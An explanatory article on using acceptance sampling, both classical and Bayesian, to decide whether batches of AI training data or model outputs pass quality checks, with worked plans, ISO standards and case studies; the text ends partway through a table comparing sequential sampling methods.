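# Bayesian acceptance sampling for batches of AI training data and model outputs

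## Accepting or rejecting a batch on the strength of a sample

Acceptance sampling is a method of quality control in which an inspector examines a random sample from a batch, counts the defective items and uses the count to accept or reject the whole batch. Manufacturers and armed forces developed it for goods that were too numerous to check one by one, or that testing would destroy. The Bayesian form also takes into account what the inspector already knows about such batches and how much harm each kind of wrong decision would do.

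Data for AI systems raises the same problem. Suppose a team has used a language model to generate 100,000 question-and-answer pairs for training another model, with 50 pairs from each of 2,000 prompt templates. At three minutes a pair, checking them all would take 5,000 hours, while checking a sample of 132 would take less than seven. The team regards a batch with 1% wrong answers as good and one with 5% as bad, and it has to decide from the sample whether to use the batch for training.

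The batch is the fixed, listed set of 100,000 pairs, which the team accepts or rejects as a whole. Quality-control writers usually call a batch a "lot". Each pair is an item, and the defect rate is the share of items that fail the stated requirement. Rejection covers whatever the team does with a batch it has not accepted, such as deleting it, generating it again or checking every item by hand.

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, applied acceptance sampling to labelled datasets, to their knowledge for the first time. They found that annotation projects mostly choose their inspection samples without justification and often make them too small. They also found that simply deciding whether to accept or reject a batch can require inspecting up to 50% fewer items than estimating its error rate with comparable guarantees,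 though it doesn't give a precise estimate of that rate.

### Producer and consumer

*Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* (Uhlig et al., 2024) describes a producer, who supplies the batch and mainly wants it accepted, and a consumer, who mainly wants it to be sound. A later paper on costs, *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Utility Functions* (Uhlig et al., 2025), defines the consumer as whichever party accepts or rejects the batch, which includes customs officers and food inspectors. This wider definition suits AI data better because often there is no sale.

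When a company orders labels from an annotation vendor, the vendor is the producer and the company is the consumer. In an internal pipeline, the data team is the producer and the team that trains the model is the consumer, and one employer pays for the mistakes of both. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, treats inspection between two departments of a firm as the case where the firm normally knows what a defective item costs. That is optimistic for training data, because it is hard to quantify the harm one wrong answer does to the finished model.

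A model that generates a batch has no stake in whether it is accepted, so the producer is the group of people who chose the model, wrote the prompts and would have to redo the work if it were rejected. Often they also intend to use the data, and then the people who want the batch accepted are the ones judging it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, prohibits this in labelling work by requiring that different people label and review the data within any one task. An auditor of generated data would do well to adopt the same rule.

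### The sampling plan and its two risks

Under a sampling plan (n, c), the auditor draws n items at random, judges each one, and accepts the batch if the number of defective items is at most c, the acceptance number. For the 100,000 pairs, with n = 132 and c = 3, the auditor accepts the batch if the sample has three or fewer wrong answers and rejects it otherwise. Drawing at random means that every set of 132 pairs is equally likely to be the sample.

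Any such plan can go wrong in two ways. The producer's risk (α) is the probability that the plan rejects a batch whose defect rate is at the stated good level, here 1%. The consumer's risk (β) is the probability that it accepts a batch at the stated bad level, here 5%. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives 5% for α and 10% for β as the standard limits, but allows others where mistakes are more serious. The plan (132, 3) comes from a search for the smallest sample that meets both limits.

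To find the two risks one needs the probability of acceptance at a given defect rate. Let N be the number of items in the batch and D the number of defective ones. The sample contains exactly i defective items if the auditor happens to draw i of the D defective items and n − i of the N − D sound ones. Counting the ways to do this, dividing by the number of all possible samples, and adding up the cases from 0 to c gives the hypergeometric formula:

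$$P(\text{accept}) = \sum_{i=0}^{c} \frac{\binom{D}{i}\binom{N-D}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

This formula applies to a finite batch. Sometimes the object of the decision is a process, meaning whatever produces the batches: an annotation team, say, or a model with its prompts. A process has no fixed number of items. Its defect rate p is a long-run probability, and if each new item is defective with probability p independently of the others, the binomial formula applies:

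$$P(\text{accept}) = \sum_{i=0}^{c} \binom{n}{i} p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i}$$

The two formulas rest on different assumptions. The finite-batch formula requires only that the auditor draw at random from the full list, whether the wrong answers are scattered or all come from a few bad templates. The process formula assumes that defects arise independently, and 50 outputs from one template may well violate that assumption.

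The binomial formula approximates the hypergeometric one when the sample is a small part of the batch. Klie and colleagues cite the rule of thumb that n/N should be below 0.1, and warn that annotation batches are often too small to satisfy it. In the running example n/N is about 0.001, and the two formulas differ by less than 0.02 percentage points. They differ more in a nearly identical plan with a much smaller batch. *Attribute Sampling Plans* works through n = 134 and c = 3 for a batch of 1,000, where the sample is more than 13% of the batch. The hypergeometric formula gives 96.6% acceptance at a 1% defect rate and 7.8% at 5%, while the binomial gives 95.4% and 9.3%. The binomial overstates both risks, so an auditor relying on it would inspect more items than necessary.

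### The operating characteristic curve

Plotting the probability of acceptance against the true defect rate gives the operating characteristic curve of a plan. For n = 132 and c = 3 on the batch of 100,000 it runs through these points:

| True defect rate | Defective pairs in the batch | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 99.5% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 95.6% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 72.8% |
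| 3% | 3,000 | 43.8% |
| 4% | 4,000 | 22.2% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 9.9% |
| 7% | 7,000 | 1.5% |

The producer's risk is 4.4% and the consumer's risk is 9.9%, both just inside the customary limits. A sample of 132 contains an average of 1.3 defective pairs if the defect rate is 1% and 6.6 if it is 5%, and the risks stay within the limits because the acceptance number of 3 lies between these averages.

In the middle of the table, a batch with 3% wrong answers, three times the good level, has a 44% chance of being accepted. The chance is even at about 2.8%. Klie and colleagues call the range between the good and the bad level the indifference zone, and assume that quality there is good enough for borderline acceptance. The auditor should check that this is true of the data being audited. If 3% wrong answers would do real harm, 5% is too high a figure for the bad level.

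An ideal curve would be a vertical step, with every batch accepted up to the permitted rate and every batch rejected above it. Only checking every item achieves this, but larger samples come closer. In an example in *Attribute Sampling Plans* with a batch of 500 and a good level of 5%, lowering the bad level from 15% to 8% raises the sample from 51 items to 226. Setting the acceptance number to zero makes a plan stricter mostly by moving the curve to the left, so more good batches are rejected too. With n = 132 and c = 0, the plan would accept a good batch with a rate of 1% only 27% of the time.

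A rule can have an operating characteristic curve even if it isn't written as a sampling plan. For each type of training data, such as text or images, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China call for a hand check of at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96% must be free of illegal or harmful content. Checking exactly 4,000 items gives the plan (4,000, 160), which accepts the data if the sample contains at most 160 offending items. By the binomial formula, data with 3% offending items almost always passes, and data with 5% passes about 0.2% of the time. Data exactly at the 4% limit passes 52% of the time, because the pass mark is set at the limit itself. To reduce the chance of accepting such data (the consumer's risk) to the customary 10%, the acceptance number would have to be about 143 instead of 160.

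The same agencies test a model's outputs with at least 1,000 questions drawn from a prepared bank, and at least 90% of the outputs must pass. With the minimum number of questions, this is the plan (1,000, 100), which allows up to 100 failures. The test evaluates the model as a process, on the kind of question the bank contains. For ordinary labelling, the agencies require a manual check of a sample from each batch, and new labels if the sample is inaccurate. They set no sample size for this check, so its two risks can't be calculated.

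### From the sample back to the defect rate

Both risks are probabilities of a decision given a known defect rate. The auditor instead knows the sample result, such as two wrong answers in 132, and wants to know what it implies about the other 99,868 pairs. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024) call the classical risks "operationally useless" at the moment of inspection, because nobody then knows the defect rate they depend on. They do consider the risks useful for designing a plan, since people usually have a fair idea of which defect rates are tolerable.

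It is easy to confuse the probability of accepting a batch of a given quality with the probability that an accepted batch has that quality. Klie and colleagues do this when they write that an accepted batch has an error rate below the good level "with a chance of β". β is the probability of accepting a batch at the bad level. Any probability for the quality of an accepted batch depends on how common bad batches were before inspection, as well as on the two risks.

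The auditor uses Bayes' rule to estimate the batch's defect rate from the sample. She begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible defect rates that expresses what she knows before inspection. For each possible rate, she multiplies the prior probability by the probability of the observed sample at that rate. She then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior, her distribution over defect rates after inspection.

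For a proportion, the beta distribution makes this very easy. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and its density at a defect rate x is

$$f(x) = \frac{x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}, \qquad 0 < x < 1,$$

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability one. The mean is a/(a + b). Now suppose the auditor finds y defective items among n. At a defect rate x, the probability of this result is proportional to x^y (1 − x)^(n−y). Multiplying the two expressions only adds the exponents, so the posterior is again a beta distribution, with parameters a + y and b + n − y. The defects add to the first parameter and the sound items to the second.

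For example, suppose the prior is Beta(1, 49), which has a mean of 2% and gives an 8% probability that the rate of wrong answers exceeds 5%. Göb and colleagues recommend setting the first parameter to 1 as a simple choice when one expects low defect rates. The auditor inspects 50 pairs and finds no wrong answers. The posterior is then Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1% and a 0.6% probability that the rate exceeds 5%. If she had found three wrong answers, the posterior would have been Beta(4, 96), with a mean of 4% and a probability of about 26% that the rate exceeds 5%.

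The parameters work like a record of earlier inspections. A prior with a + b = 50 affects the posterior mean as much as 50 inspected items, so here the prior and the sample count equally, and the posterior mean of 4% lies halfway between the prior mean of 2% and the sample's 6%. The method is open to criticism because a prior with a + b = 5,000 would hardly change after 50 observations, and somebody has to justify giving it that much weight.

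Strictly, the beta distribution here describes the defect rate of the process, not of the batch. Göb and colleagues treat a batch as a segment of the process's output, so a prior for the process implies one for the batch. For a large batch, the two rates differ only slightly. If the process has a defect rate of 1% and defects are independent, a batch of 100,000 will contain 1,000 defective items on average, with a standard deviation of about 31, so its defect rate will almost certainly be between 0.9% and 1.1%. A batch of 200 from the same process could easily contain no defective items or five.

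### From Bell Laboratories to the ISO standards

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Laboratories published the first of the classical models in 1929 and a fuller set of tables in 1941. The 1929 model already took costs into account. As Hald presents it, the manufacturer's process normally runs at a known low defect rate but sometimes goes wrong. The manufacturer sets the chance of passing a batch with an intolerable defect rate at 10%, then picks the plan that requires the least inspection on average.

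Military purchasing made the method routine. The US Army and Navy each had sampling schemes in the Second World War, and Göb and colleagues describe the military standard MIL-STD-105A of 1950 as a compromise between them. Four revisions followed, the last in 1989. In 1974 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued the 1963 American text, with minor changes, as ISO 2859. The wording changed over the decades, but the core idea and the tables stayed the same.

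The current edition of ISO 2859-1, the main part of the standard, is *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), which replaced the 1999 edition in January 2026. Its scope explicitly includes "data or records". ISO intends the tables for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process, and provides rules for switching to stricter or lighter inspection as results come in. Those rules use results from past batches, but without a prior. ISO 2859-2, the part for isolated batches, better fits a single batch of 100,000 generated pairs.

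A second tradition started from the costs and the prior. In 1951 Weibull proposed choosing plans around the break-even defect rate, at which accepting and rejecting a batch cost the same. Hald in 1960 and Pfanzagl in 1963 looked for the plan with the lowest average cost over a prior distribution. By 1978 Hald was arguing that choosing a plan from two stated risks should "only be used as a last resort", because the usual 5% and 10% do not depend on the size of the batch or the money at stake.

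The standards hardly adopted Bayesian methods. Uhlig and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the heavy calculations and the belief that a prior introduces subjectivity. Computers can now handle the calculations, but the concern about subjectivity remains. They suggest ways to reduce it, such as deriving priors from recorded data or letting the producer and consumer each state their own.

### The ISO draft on prior information

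Opinion at ISO has since shifted. Its subcommittee on acceptance sampling now describes the use of prior information as "becoming paramount" for its work. The subcommittee already has one standard in the area, ISO 28596, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2022). This standard gives two-stage plans for audits and for inspection under prior information, and its applications include accounting entries. A broader technical report, ISO/DTR 24962, is in draft. ISO technical reports give information and guidance but set no requirements.

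The abstract of ISO's draft *Sampling-based conformity assessment* lists AI-based classification systems as an application. Each item is then an object paired with the class the system assigned to it, and it conforms if that class is correct. The abstract does not list generated answers, but they fall under the draft's general scope, which covers any process that produces separate physical or digital units whose conformity can be assessed.

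The draft has three main parts. The first is based on risk. The user states which defect rates are acceptable and what probability of a bad batch she will tolerate given the sample result, then calculates the sample size n and acceptance number c from these. The second part replaces the risks with a utility function that combines the benefits of an accepted batch, the damage from defects and the cost of testing. It also includes tables of ready-made plans. The third deals with batches that arrive in series, where each result updates the prior and older data gradually loses weight.

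Work on the project began in December 2023, according to DIN, the German standards institute. Vandenbemden, a member of the group behind the related research papers, reported in *Standards Update* in October 2025 that a draft was circulating for comment. ISO registered the final text for formal approval on 28 April 2026. It was in the approval phase in June and had not been published by late August.

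ISO also says that the draft does not cover bulk material or inspection by measurement on a scale rather than pass-or-fail judgement. The draft generally uses the binomial formula, which ISO concedes suits a process better than a batch, and mentions the hypergeometric as an adjustment. The choice of formula hardly matters for 100,000 pairs. The draft also assumes that the inspector makes no mistakes, which matters much more. That may be tolerable when checking the diameter of a bolt, but two competent people can disagree about whether a generated answer is wrong. If the true defect rate is near 1%, a reviewer who wrongly fails one sound answer in a hundred will roughly double the number of defects the auditor counts.

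## Defining the batch, the item and the defect

A plan such as (132, 3) has its stated risks only if the team has already decided which pairs belong to the batch, what counts as one item and what makes an item defective. The team should write these choices down before anyone looks at a sampled item, because changing any one of them once people know the result could turn a rejection into an acceptance.

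### Which items belong together

ISO defines a lot as a definite part of a population, "constituted under essentially the same conditions" with respect to the purpose of the sampling. For AI data, the conditions that matter are those that could change the defect rate: who labelled the data, which model version generated it, and with which prompts.

Changes in how data is generated or labelled can greatly change the rate and kinds of defects. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examined language models' labels for names in text and found that, on one benchmark, different prompts led to substantially different mixtures of errors. *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (2026), which covers generated conversations about text-message scams, reports that 49.8% of labels were corrected in the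 first version of the dataset and 3.9% in the second, after changes to the prompts and the simulated characters. If both versions were pooled into one batch, its defect rate would not describe either version.

Pooling can also get bad data accepted. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 templates in the running example give 1% wrong answers, while the 200 templates written later give 10%. The defect rate over all 100,000 pairs is 1.9%, and the plan (132, 3) accepts the batch about 76% of the time. An average sample contains only 13 pairs from the newer templates, with 1.3 wrong answers among them. If the team makes the 10,000 newer pairs a separate batch and inspects 132 of them, that batch passes less than once in a thousand times. The other 90,000 pairs still pass about 96% of the time under the same plan.

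The split adds another 6.6 hours of inspection, so the team can't keep dividing batches indefinitely. With one batch per template, the plan would require 132 inspections in a batch of 50. A sensible rule is to separate sources when the team has some reason to expect different defect rates and could act on the difference, for instance by keeping one vendor's labels and returning another's. An annotator's work warrants its own batch if there is enough of it to justify a sample.

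Pooling can also lead an auditor to reject good data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a hand check of all 400,000 scanned documents in a collection that researchers use to test document classifiers. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, but the rate ranged from 1.5% for documents labelled as résumés to 31.3% for those labelled as letters. An auditor with a 5% limit would reject the whole collection, although four of its sixteen categories, with about 100,000 documents, are below that limit.

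Separating items by source requires a record of where each came from. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, audited a collection of synthetic Japanese speech about handovers between care workers. The records listed the generating models by aliases that can point to different versions over time. Individual clips were not labelled with the version of the speech system or code that made them, and one prompt used for automatic checking had no version either. As a result, nobody can establish afterwards which clips were made under the same conditions. Chang and Zhu recommend storing each item's source, generator, prompt, temperature setting and code version, and whether it has been through a filter.

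Chang and Zhu also kept three populations apart, never using a count from one as the denominator for another: everything the pipeline had produced, including defects planted on purpose; 113 recordings selected for internal review; and the lists of clips for training, which exclude the planted defects. Reviewers corrected eight of the twelve notes they examined for mistakes. Those twelve notes were not a random sample of the 313 clips on the later training list, so 67% should not be reported as that list's error rate.

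### Choosing the level of the item

The same errors give very different defect rates depending on what the auditor counts. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *SwissGov-RSD*, used a language model to transfer word-by-word labels from English texts to their translations. They then corrected 50 randomly chosen texts by hand for each language pair:

| Language pair | Labels corrected | Texts with at least one correction |
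|---|---|---|
| English–German | 58 of 3,379 (1.7%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| English–Italian | 81 of 3,361 (2.4%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| English–French | 137 of 3,916 (3.5%) | 23 of 50 (46%) |

Against a bad level of 5%, the defect rate looks tolerable when the item is a label but far too high when it is a text. No fixed formula converts one rate into the other, because corrections can cluster in the same texts. If the 58 German corrections had been independent of one another, about 69% of the texts would have needed at least one, but only 34% did. This clustering also affects the sample size.

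Klie and colleagues recommend sampling at least whole sentences when the labels mark spans of text, because spans in one sentence often depend on each other. For the same reason, they prefer sampling a whole image to sampling a single bounding box, the rectangle that marks an object in it. The most common error with boxes may also be a missing box. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators recheck 5,000 images from the COCO collection, which originally had 36,781 boxes. The new annotations revealed 16,219 objects without a box, 7,736 badly placed boxes and 254 boxes with the wrong class. An auditor who sampled only from the existing boxes would miss the objects without a box, which make up two thirds of these errors.

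If the auditor samples images, all the errors are visible, but each image has almost five on average. A rule that fails an image for any error might reject nearly every image, so the auditor would have to allow some number of errors per image or count only those that matter for the intended use.

Conversations raise the same difficulty. If 1,000 conversations of ten turns each contain 500 wrong turns, the defect rate by turn is 5%. The rate by conversation can range from 5%, if the wrong turns fill 50 conversations, to 50%, if each is in a different conversation. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from patients' questions, argues for evaluating whole conversations because a model that answers the first question perfectly and a later one wrongly can have a respectable average, yet the patient can't tell which answer to trust.

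Longer conversations also give a system more chances to fail. In tests of voice agents, *EVA-Bench* (2026) found at least one policy violation in 61% of conversations, but systems that stalled early had fewer chances to violate a policy. One system's violation rate rose from 48% to 63% when only completed conversations were counted. Auditors should therefore count failure to finish a conversation as a separate defect.

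The best item is usually the smallest unit that the team would keep or discard as a whole and that a reviewer can judge without seeing the rest. In the running example, this is the question-and-answer pair. The good and bad levels must then also be defined for pairs, since a 5% limit for pairs is little guide to what is tolerable for sentences or templates.

### Writing down what counts as a defect

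ISO calls a defect a nonconformity and defines it as the non-fulfilment of a requirement. An item with one or more nonconformities is nonconforming, so an answer with three mistakes counts as one nonconforming item. The number of nonconforming items therefore depends on how precise the requirement is.

The original release of RVL-CDIP did not define its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write definitions before they could count errors. Bank cheques, for example, appeared under both "budget" and "invoice". Cheques made up 8.8% of the budget documents reviewed and 3.8% of the invoices, so the new rules assigned them to "budget", and every cheque labelled as an invoice became an error. If the rules had assigned cheques to "invoice", the cheques labelled as budget documents would have been the errors instead.

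Reviewers also need to know the difficult cases in advance. An earlier study by Larson and colleagues, based on 1,000 training documents per category, estimated an error rate of 8.1%, not counting documents that fitted several categories. The full check of the training documents found 9.0%, and sampling error alone cannot explain the difference. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category see more borderline documents, and that some errors become apparent only across many documents. They revised their rules during about two years of checking. An auditor with a sample of 132 should revise the rule on a separate set of practice items, then finalize it before drawing the real sample.

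Automatic checks also need a fixed rule. The 3.9% in the second scam dataset came from 439 corrected conversations out of 10,985. A later version of the checking program, with broader rules, produced another 5,734 findings, and it was still undecided whether these were real errors. Until that is decided, the 3.9% is only the rate under the narrower rules.

A single pass/fail rule may also be too coarse, because an error rate doesn't distinguish a dataset with many harmless confusions from one with a few serious ones. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) studied wildlife records from Kenya that could determine payments to landowners in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*. Labelling cattle as a lion adds a rare species to the record, while confusing two common, closely related species may hardly matter. A standard measure of diversity was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 after experts corrected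 them.

The usual remedy is to define classes of defect and give each its own limit. For the generated pairs, a severe defect might be an answer that would endanger someone who followed it, and a minor defect might be a correct answer in the wrong format. The acceptance number would stay at 3 for wrong answers in general, but would be 0 for severe defects and higher than 3 for minor defects. All the limits can apply to the same 132 pairs.

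Each added limit makes it harder for a good batch to pass. Suppose 1% of the answers are wrong and a tenth of these are severe. Adding the severe limit raises the probability of rejection from 4.4% to about 15%. Yet requiring no severe defects in a sample of 132 is weak protection against rare ones. A batch in which 0.1% of answers are dangerous still passes the severe limit 88% of the time. If that is unacceptable, the team needs a larger sample or a targeted search for dangerous answers.

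### Items on which reviewers disagree

Some disagreements between reviewers come from one reviewer's mistake and call for a statistical correction. Others remain after competent people have discussed the item, because the question is ambiguous or the rule doesn't cover the case. The auditor has to decide beforehand how to count these unresolved items.

The definition of a defect can change the measured defect rate considerably. In RVL-CDIP, 3.8% of the documents had the wrong label when a correct one was available, 5.2% fitted no category, and 1.5% fitted more than one. Another 1.0% remained unresolved after the project lead reviewed them again. Larson and Leach count the first three groups as errors, for a rate of 10.5%, and also report a rate of 11.5% that includes the unresolved documents. Counting only the first group would give 3.8% from the same judgements.

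Penquitt and colleagues preserved disagreement among annotators by pooling at least eleven judgments of each object into a probability for each class. When they counted objects of any size with a probability of at least 50%, the missing boxes in COCO amounted to 44.1% of the original number. When they required a probability of at least 80% and a height of at least 40 pixels, the figure was 7.3%. Either counting rule might be right for some purpose, but a 5% limit means little until the auditor has chosen one.

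*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) sorted corrections into essential, optional, erroneous and not assessable. An auditor could put disputed pairs in a similar "not assessable" class and count them as defects. This is reasonable for training data, since a question with two defensible answers is a poor example if the data presents only one of them as correct. Dropping disputed pairs from the sample or replacing them with easier ones would be wrong, because both favour acceptance. If the sample contains three clearly wrong answers and two disputed ones, whether the batch passes depends on how the rule treats the disputed pairs, and the auditor should report this with the verdict.

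### Drawing from a frozen list

The team has to draw the sample from a complete list of the batch. It freezes the data, gives every pair an identifier and stores a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that will reveal any later change. Chang and Zhu's first training list had 221 clips and the next had the same 221 plus 92 more, so a verdict on "the dataset" would be ambiguous. Empty outputs, refusals and duplicates stay on the list if the training run would read them. The team should remove any unwanted items before freezing the list, because changes after inspection raise separate problems.

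A random number generator then picks 132 identifiers. The auditor records the program and its seed (the starting number) so that anyone can reproduce the draw. She should choose the seed after the list is frozen, so that nobody can arrange for good pairs to land in the sample. Recording the seed also discourages a team from secretly drawing several samples and keeping the best. If a team could do this with three samples, a batch with 5% wrong answers would pass about 27% of the time instead of 10%.

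ISO calls for simple random sampling or, if the lot has recognisable parts, a sample from each part in proportion to its size. For a lot with 90,000 older pairs and 10,000 newer ones, this means sampling 119 older pairs and 13 newer ones. Both parts are then sure to appear in the sample, but 13 pairs are far too few to judge the newer templates. ISO also requires all interested parties to agree in advance on what will happen to a lot that fails.

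### Why flagged items give the wrong rate

An auditor who uses software to flag probable errors can get the defect rate badly wrong by inspecting only the flagged items or by taking the share of items flagged as the rate. Larson and Leach applied confident learning, which compares labels with the predictions of a model trained on them, to the 40,000 test documents of RVL-CDIP. The full check had found 11.8% of these labels wrong or unsure. Depending on the model, confident learning flagged between 2.2% and 6.6% of the documents, so the share flagged is much too low an estimate. Between 40% and 57% of the flagged documents had wrong or unsure labels, so inspecting only those documents gives a rate several times too high.

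Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, give the relation behind the second figure:

$$\text{share flagged} = \text{true defect rate} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

Recall is the share of defective items that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are defective. The most accurate model in the RVL-CDIP test had a recall of 10.5% and a precision of 57.1%. It therefore flagged only 2.2% of documents, although 11.8% were defective. The auditor can't correct the flagged rate without knowing recall, and to estimate recall she has to inspect items that the detector did not flag. The errors in RVL-CDIP were systematic, so the models learned them and became confident in the wrong labels.

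Other audits have stated this limit. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on. Such questions are an efficient place to look for mistakes in the answer key, but the error rate of the whole collection "remains unmeasured". *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found a substantive problem in 72.2% of 1,875 chatbot conversations, but all of them came from a pool already filtered for likely problems, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

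Flags are still useful for repair. In all 22 noisy image settings that Li and colleagues tested, retraining without the flagged examples improved accuracy, by 11.5 percentage points on average. Flags can also support a rejection. If a detector is known to be precise and flags 8% of a batch, the batch probably exceeds a 5% limit. A small number of flags does not give similar support for acceptance, because the detector may have missed most of the errors.

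An auditor can inspect flagged items more heavily and still estimate the overall error rate, if every item has a known, non-zero chance of selection and she weights the results accordingly. Suppose a detector flags 5,000 of the 100,000 pairs. She inspects 100 flagged pairs and finds 40 wrong, then inspects 100 of the other 95,000 and finds 2 wrong. Pooling the samples gives 21%. Weighting each group by its size gives 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2%, or 3.9%. This estimate is quite uncertain, because nearly half of it comes from two wrong pairs, each representing 950 pairs. Lin and colleagues use the same principle, but choose each item based on earlier results. On 33,403 wildlife labels, their method typically needed 603 expert reviews to establish the error rate to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee. The plan (132, 3) does not apply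 to weighted samples, because its formula assumes that every pair had the same chance of selection.

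## Choosing a sample size from two stated risks

Once the team has defined the batch, the item and the defect, it can choose the plan from four numbers: the good defect rate p₁, the bad defect rate p₂, the producer's risk α and the consumer's risk β. If X is the number of defective items in a sample of n, the plan (n, c) has to satisfy two inequalities:

$$P(X \le c;\; n, p_1) \ge 1-\alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(X \le c;\; n, p_2) \le \beta$$

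The first inequality ensures that good batches usually pass, and the second ensures that bad ones rarely do. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* writes the same conditions as equations and notes that they have no simple, direct solution. Since n and c are whole numbers, they will hardly ever satisfy the equations exactly, so in practice one looks for the smallest n that satisfies both inequalities.

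### Searching for the smallest plan

For a fixed acceptance number, inspecting more pairs makes any batch less likely to pass, because the auditor finds more wrong answers. The producer's risk therefore sets an upper limit on n, and the consumer's risk sets a lower limit. The search, which Klie and colleagues take from work by Guenther and Meeker, raises c until the two limits are compatible:

1. Start with c = 0.
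2. Find the largest n at which a good batch still passes with probability at least 1 − α.
3. Find the smallest n at which a bad batch passes with probability at most β.
4. If the n from step 3 is no larger than the n from step 2, use it with the current c. Otherwise raise c by one and go back to step 2.

With rates of 1% and 5% and risks of 5% and 10%, the search takes four rounds:

| Acceptance number c | Largest n for the producer's risk | Smallest n for the consumer's risk |
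|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 1 | 35 | 77 |
| 2 | 82 | 105 |
| 3 | 137 | 132 |

If the team allows no wrong answers, it needs at least 45 pairs to protect itself against a bad batch, but it would reject too many good batches if it sampled more than five. The smallest acceptance number that can meet both limits is c = 3, with a sample of 132 to 137 pairs. A smaller sample with the same acceptance number gives much weaker protection. For example, the plan (52, 3), which NIST works through, accepts a batch with 5% defects 74% of the time.

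### How the rates and risks change the sample

The two rates affect n far more than anything else the team has to choose. These are the smallest plans for a large batch, with the risks still at 5% and 10%:

| Good rate | Bad rate | Sample size n | Acceptance number c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 132 | 3 |
| 1% | 3% | 390 | 7 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,235 | 18 |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 4,160 | 52 |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 266 | 3 |
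| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1,335 | 3 |

In the first four rows, the sample more than triples each time the gap between the good and bad rates halves, from 2 points to 1 and then to 0.5. Random variation in the observed defect rate shrinks only with the square root of n, so telling two close rates apart takes a large sample. At three minutes a pair, separating 1% from 2% takes about 62 hours, compared with less than seven for separating 1% from 5%.

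In the last two rows, both rates are smaller, but the bad rate is still five times the good one. The acceptance number stays at 3, and the sample grows by the same factor that the rates shrink, so that it should still contain about the same number of defects. Rare but serious defects are difficult to audit because a limit of 0.5% requires inspecting ten times as many items as a limit of 5%.

Tightening the consumer's risk requires a smaller increase in sample size. With the rates back at 1% and 5%, halving β to 5% gives the plan (181, 4), and cutting it to 1% gives (259, 5). Roughly doubling the sample therefore makes the team ten times less likely to accept a batch at the 5% rate. The two risks don't measure the probability that an accepted batch is good or account for the consequences of wrong decisions.

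### Why batch size hardly matters

For the same risks, a batch of 1,000 pairs needs a sample of 128, and batches of 10,000 and ten million both need 132. The auditor's knowledge is limited mainly by how many pairs she has seen, and the number left unseen matters only when the sample is a substantial part of the batch. Klie and colleagues found that, for the plans they studied, the binomial approximation becomes adequate at about 5,000 items.

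The common rule of checking a fixed percentage therefore makes little sense. Checking 10% of the running example would mean reviewing 10,000 pairs, which would take 500 hours. In a batch of 200, 10% is only 20 pairs, and even if the team requires all 20 to be correct, a batch with 5% wrong answers passes about 34% of the time.

### Stopping before the sample is complete

The auditor can sometimes inspect fewer than 132 pairs. The simplest method is curtailment, which means stopping as soon as the verdict is certain. A fourth wrong answer fails the batch whatever the remaining pairs contain, so stopping there changes neither the decision nor its risks. With curtailment, a batch with 5% wrong answers needs 77 inspections on average. A good batch still needs almost the full sample because it seldom produces a fourth wrong answer.

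Double sampling can save work on good batches too. The auditor inspects a first sample, accepts if it is very clean, rejects if it is very poor, and draws a second sample only if the result lies between. The average number of items inspected, called the average sample number, is

$$\text{ASN} = n_1 + n_2 \times P(\text{the first sample is inconclusive})$$

The table *Values Used in Deriving Double-Sampling Plans with a Specified p1 and p2* lists plans by the ratio of the bad rate to the good rate. For a ratio of 5, it leads to two samples of about 70 each. Recalculating with the binomial formula gives samples of 69. The auditor accepts the batch if the first sample contains no wrong answers and rejects it if the sample contains four or more. Otherwise she inspects 69 more and accepts if the two samples contain at most three wrong answers in total. The producer's risk is 4.8% and the consumer's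 risk is 9.5%.

Abraham Wald extended the idea during the Second World War by allowing a decision after every item. In his test, published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945), the auditor tracks a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at a 5% defect rate divided by their probability at a 1% rate. The ratio starts at 1. Each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. She rejects when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, which is 18, and accepts when it falls to β/(1 − α), about 0.105.

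In the running example she accepts after 55 correct answers in a row. If one answer is wrong, she needs 95 pairs to accept, and each further wrong answer adds about 40. If two of the first nine answers are wrong, she rejects at once. The average numbers of pairs inspected, including the effect of overshooting the thresholds, are as follows:

| Method | 1% wrong | 3% wrong | 5% wrong | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
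| Single sample of 132 | 132 | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| The same, stopped at the fourth wrong answer | 131 | 107 | 77 | 132 |
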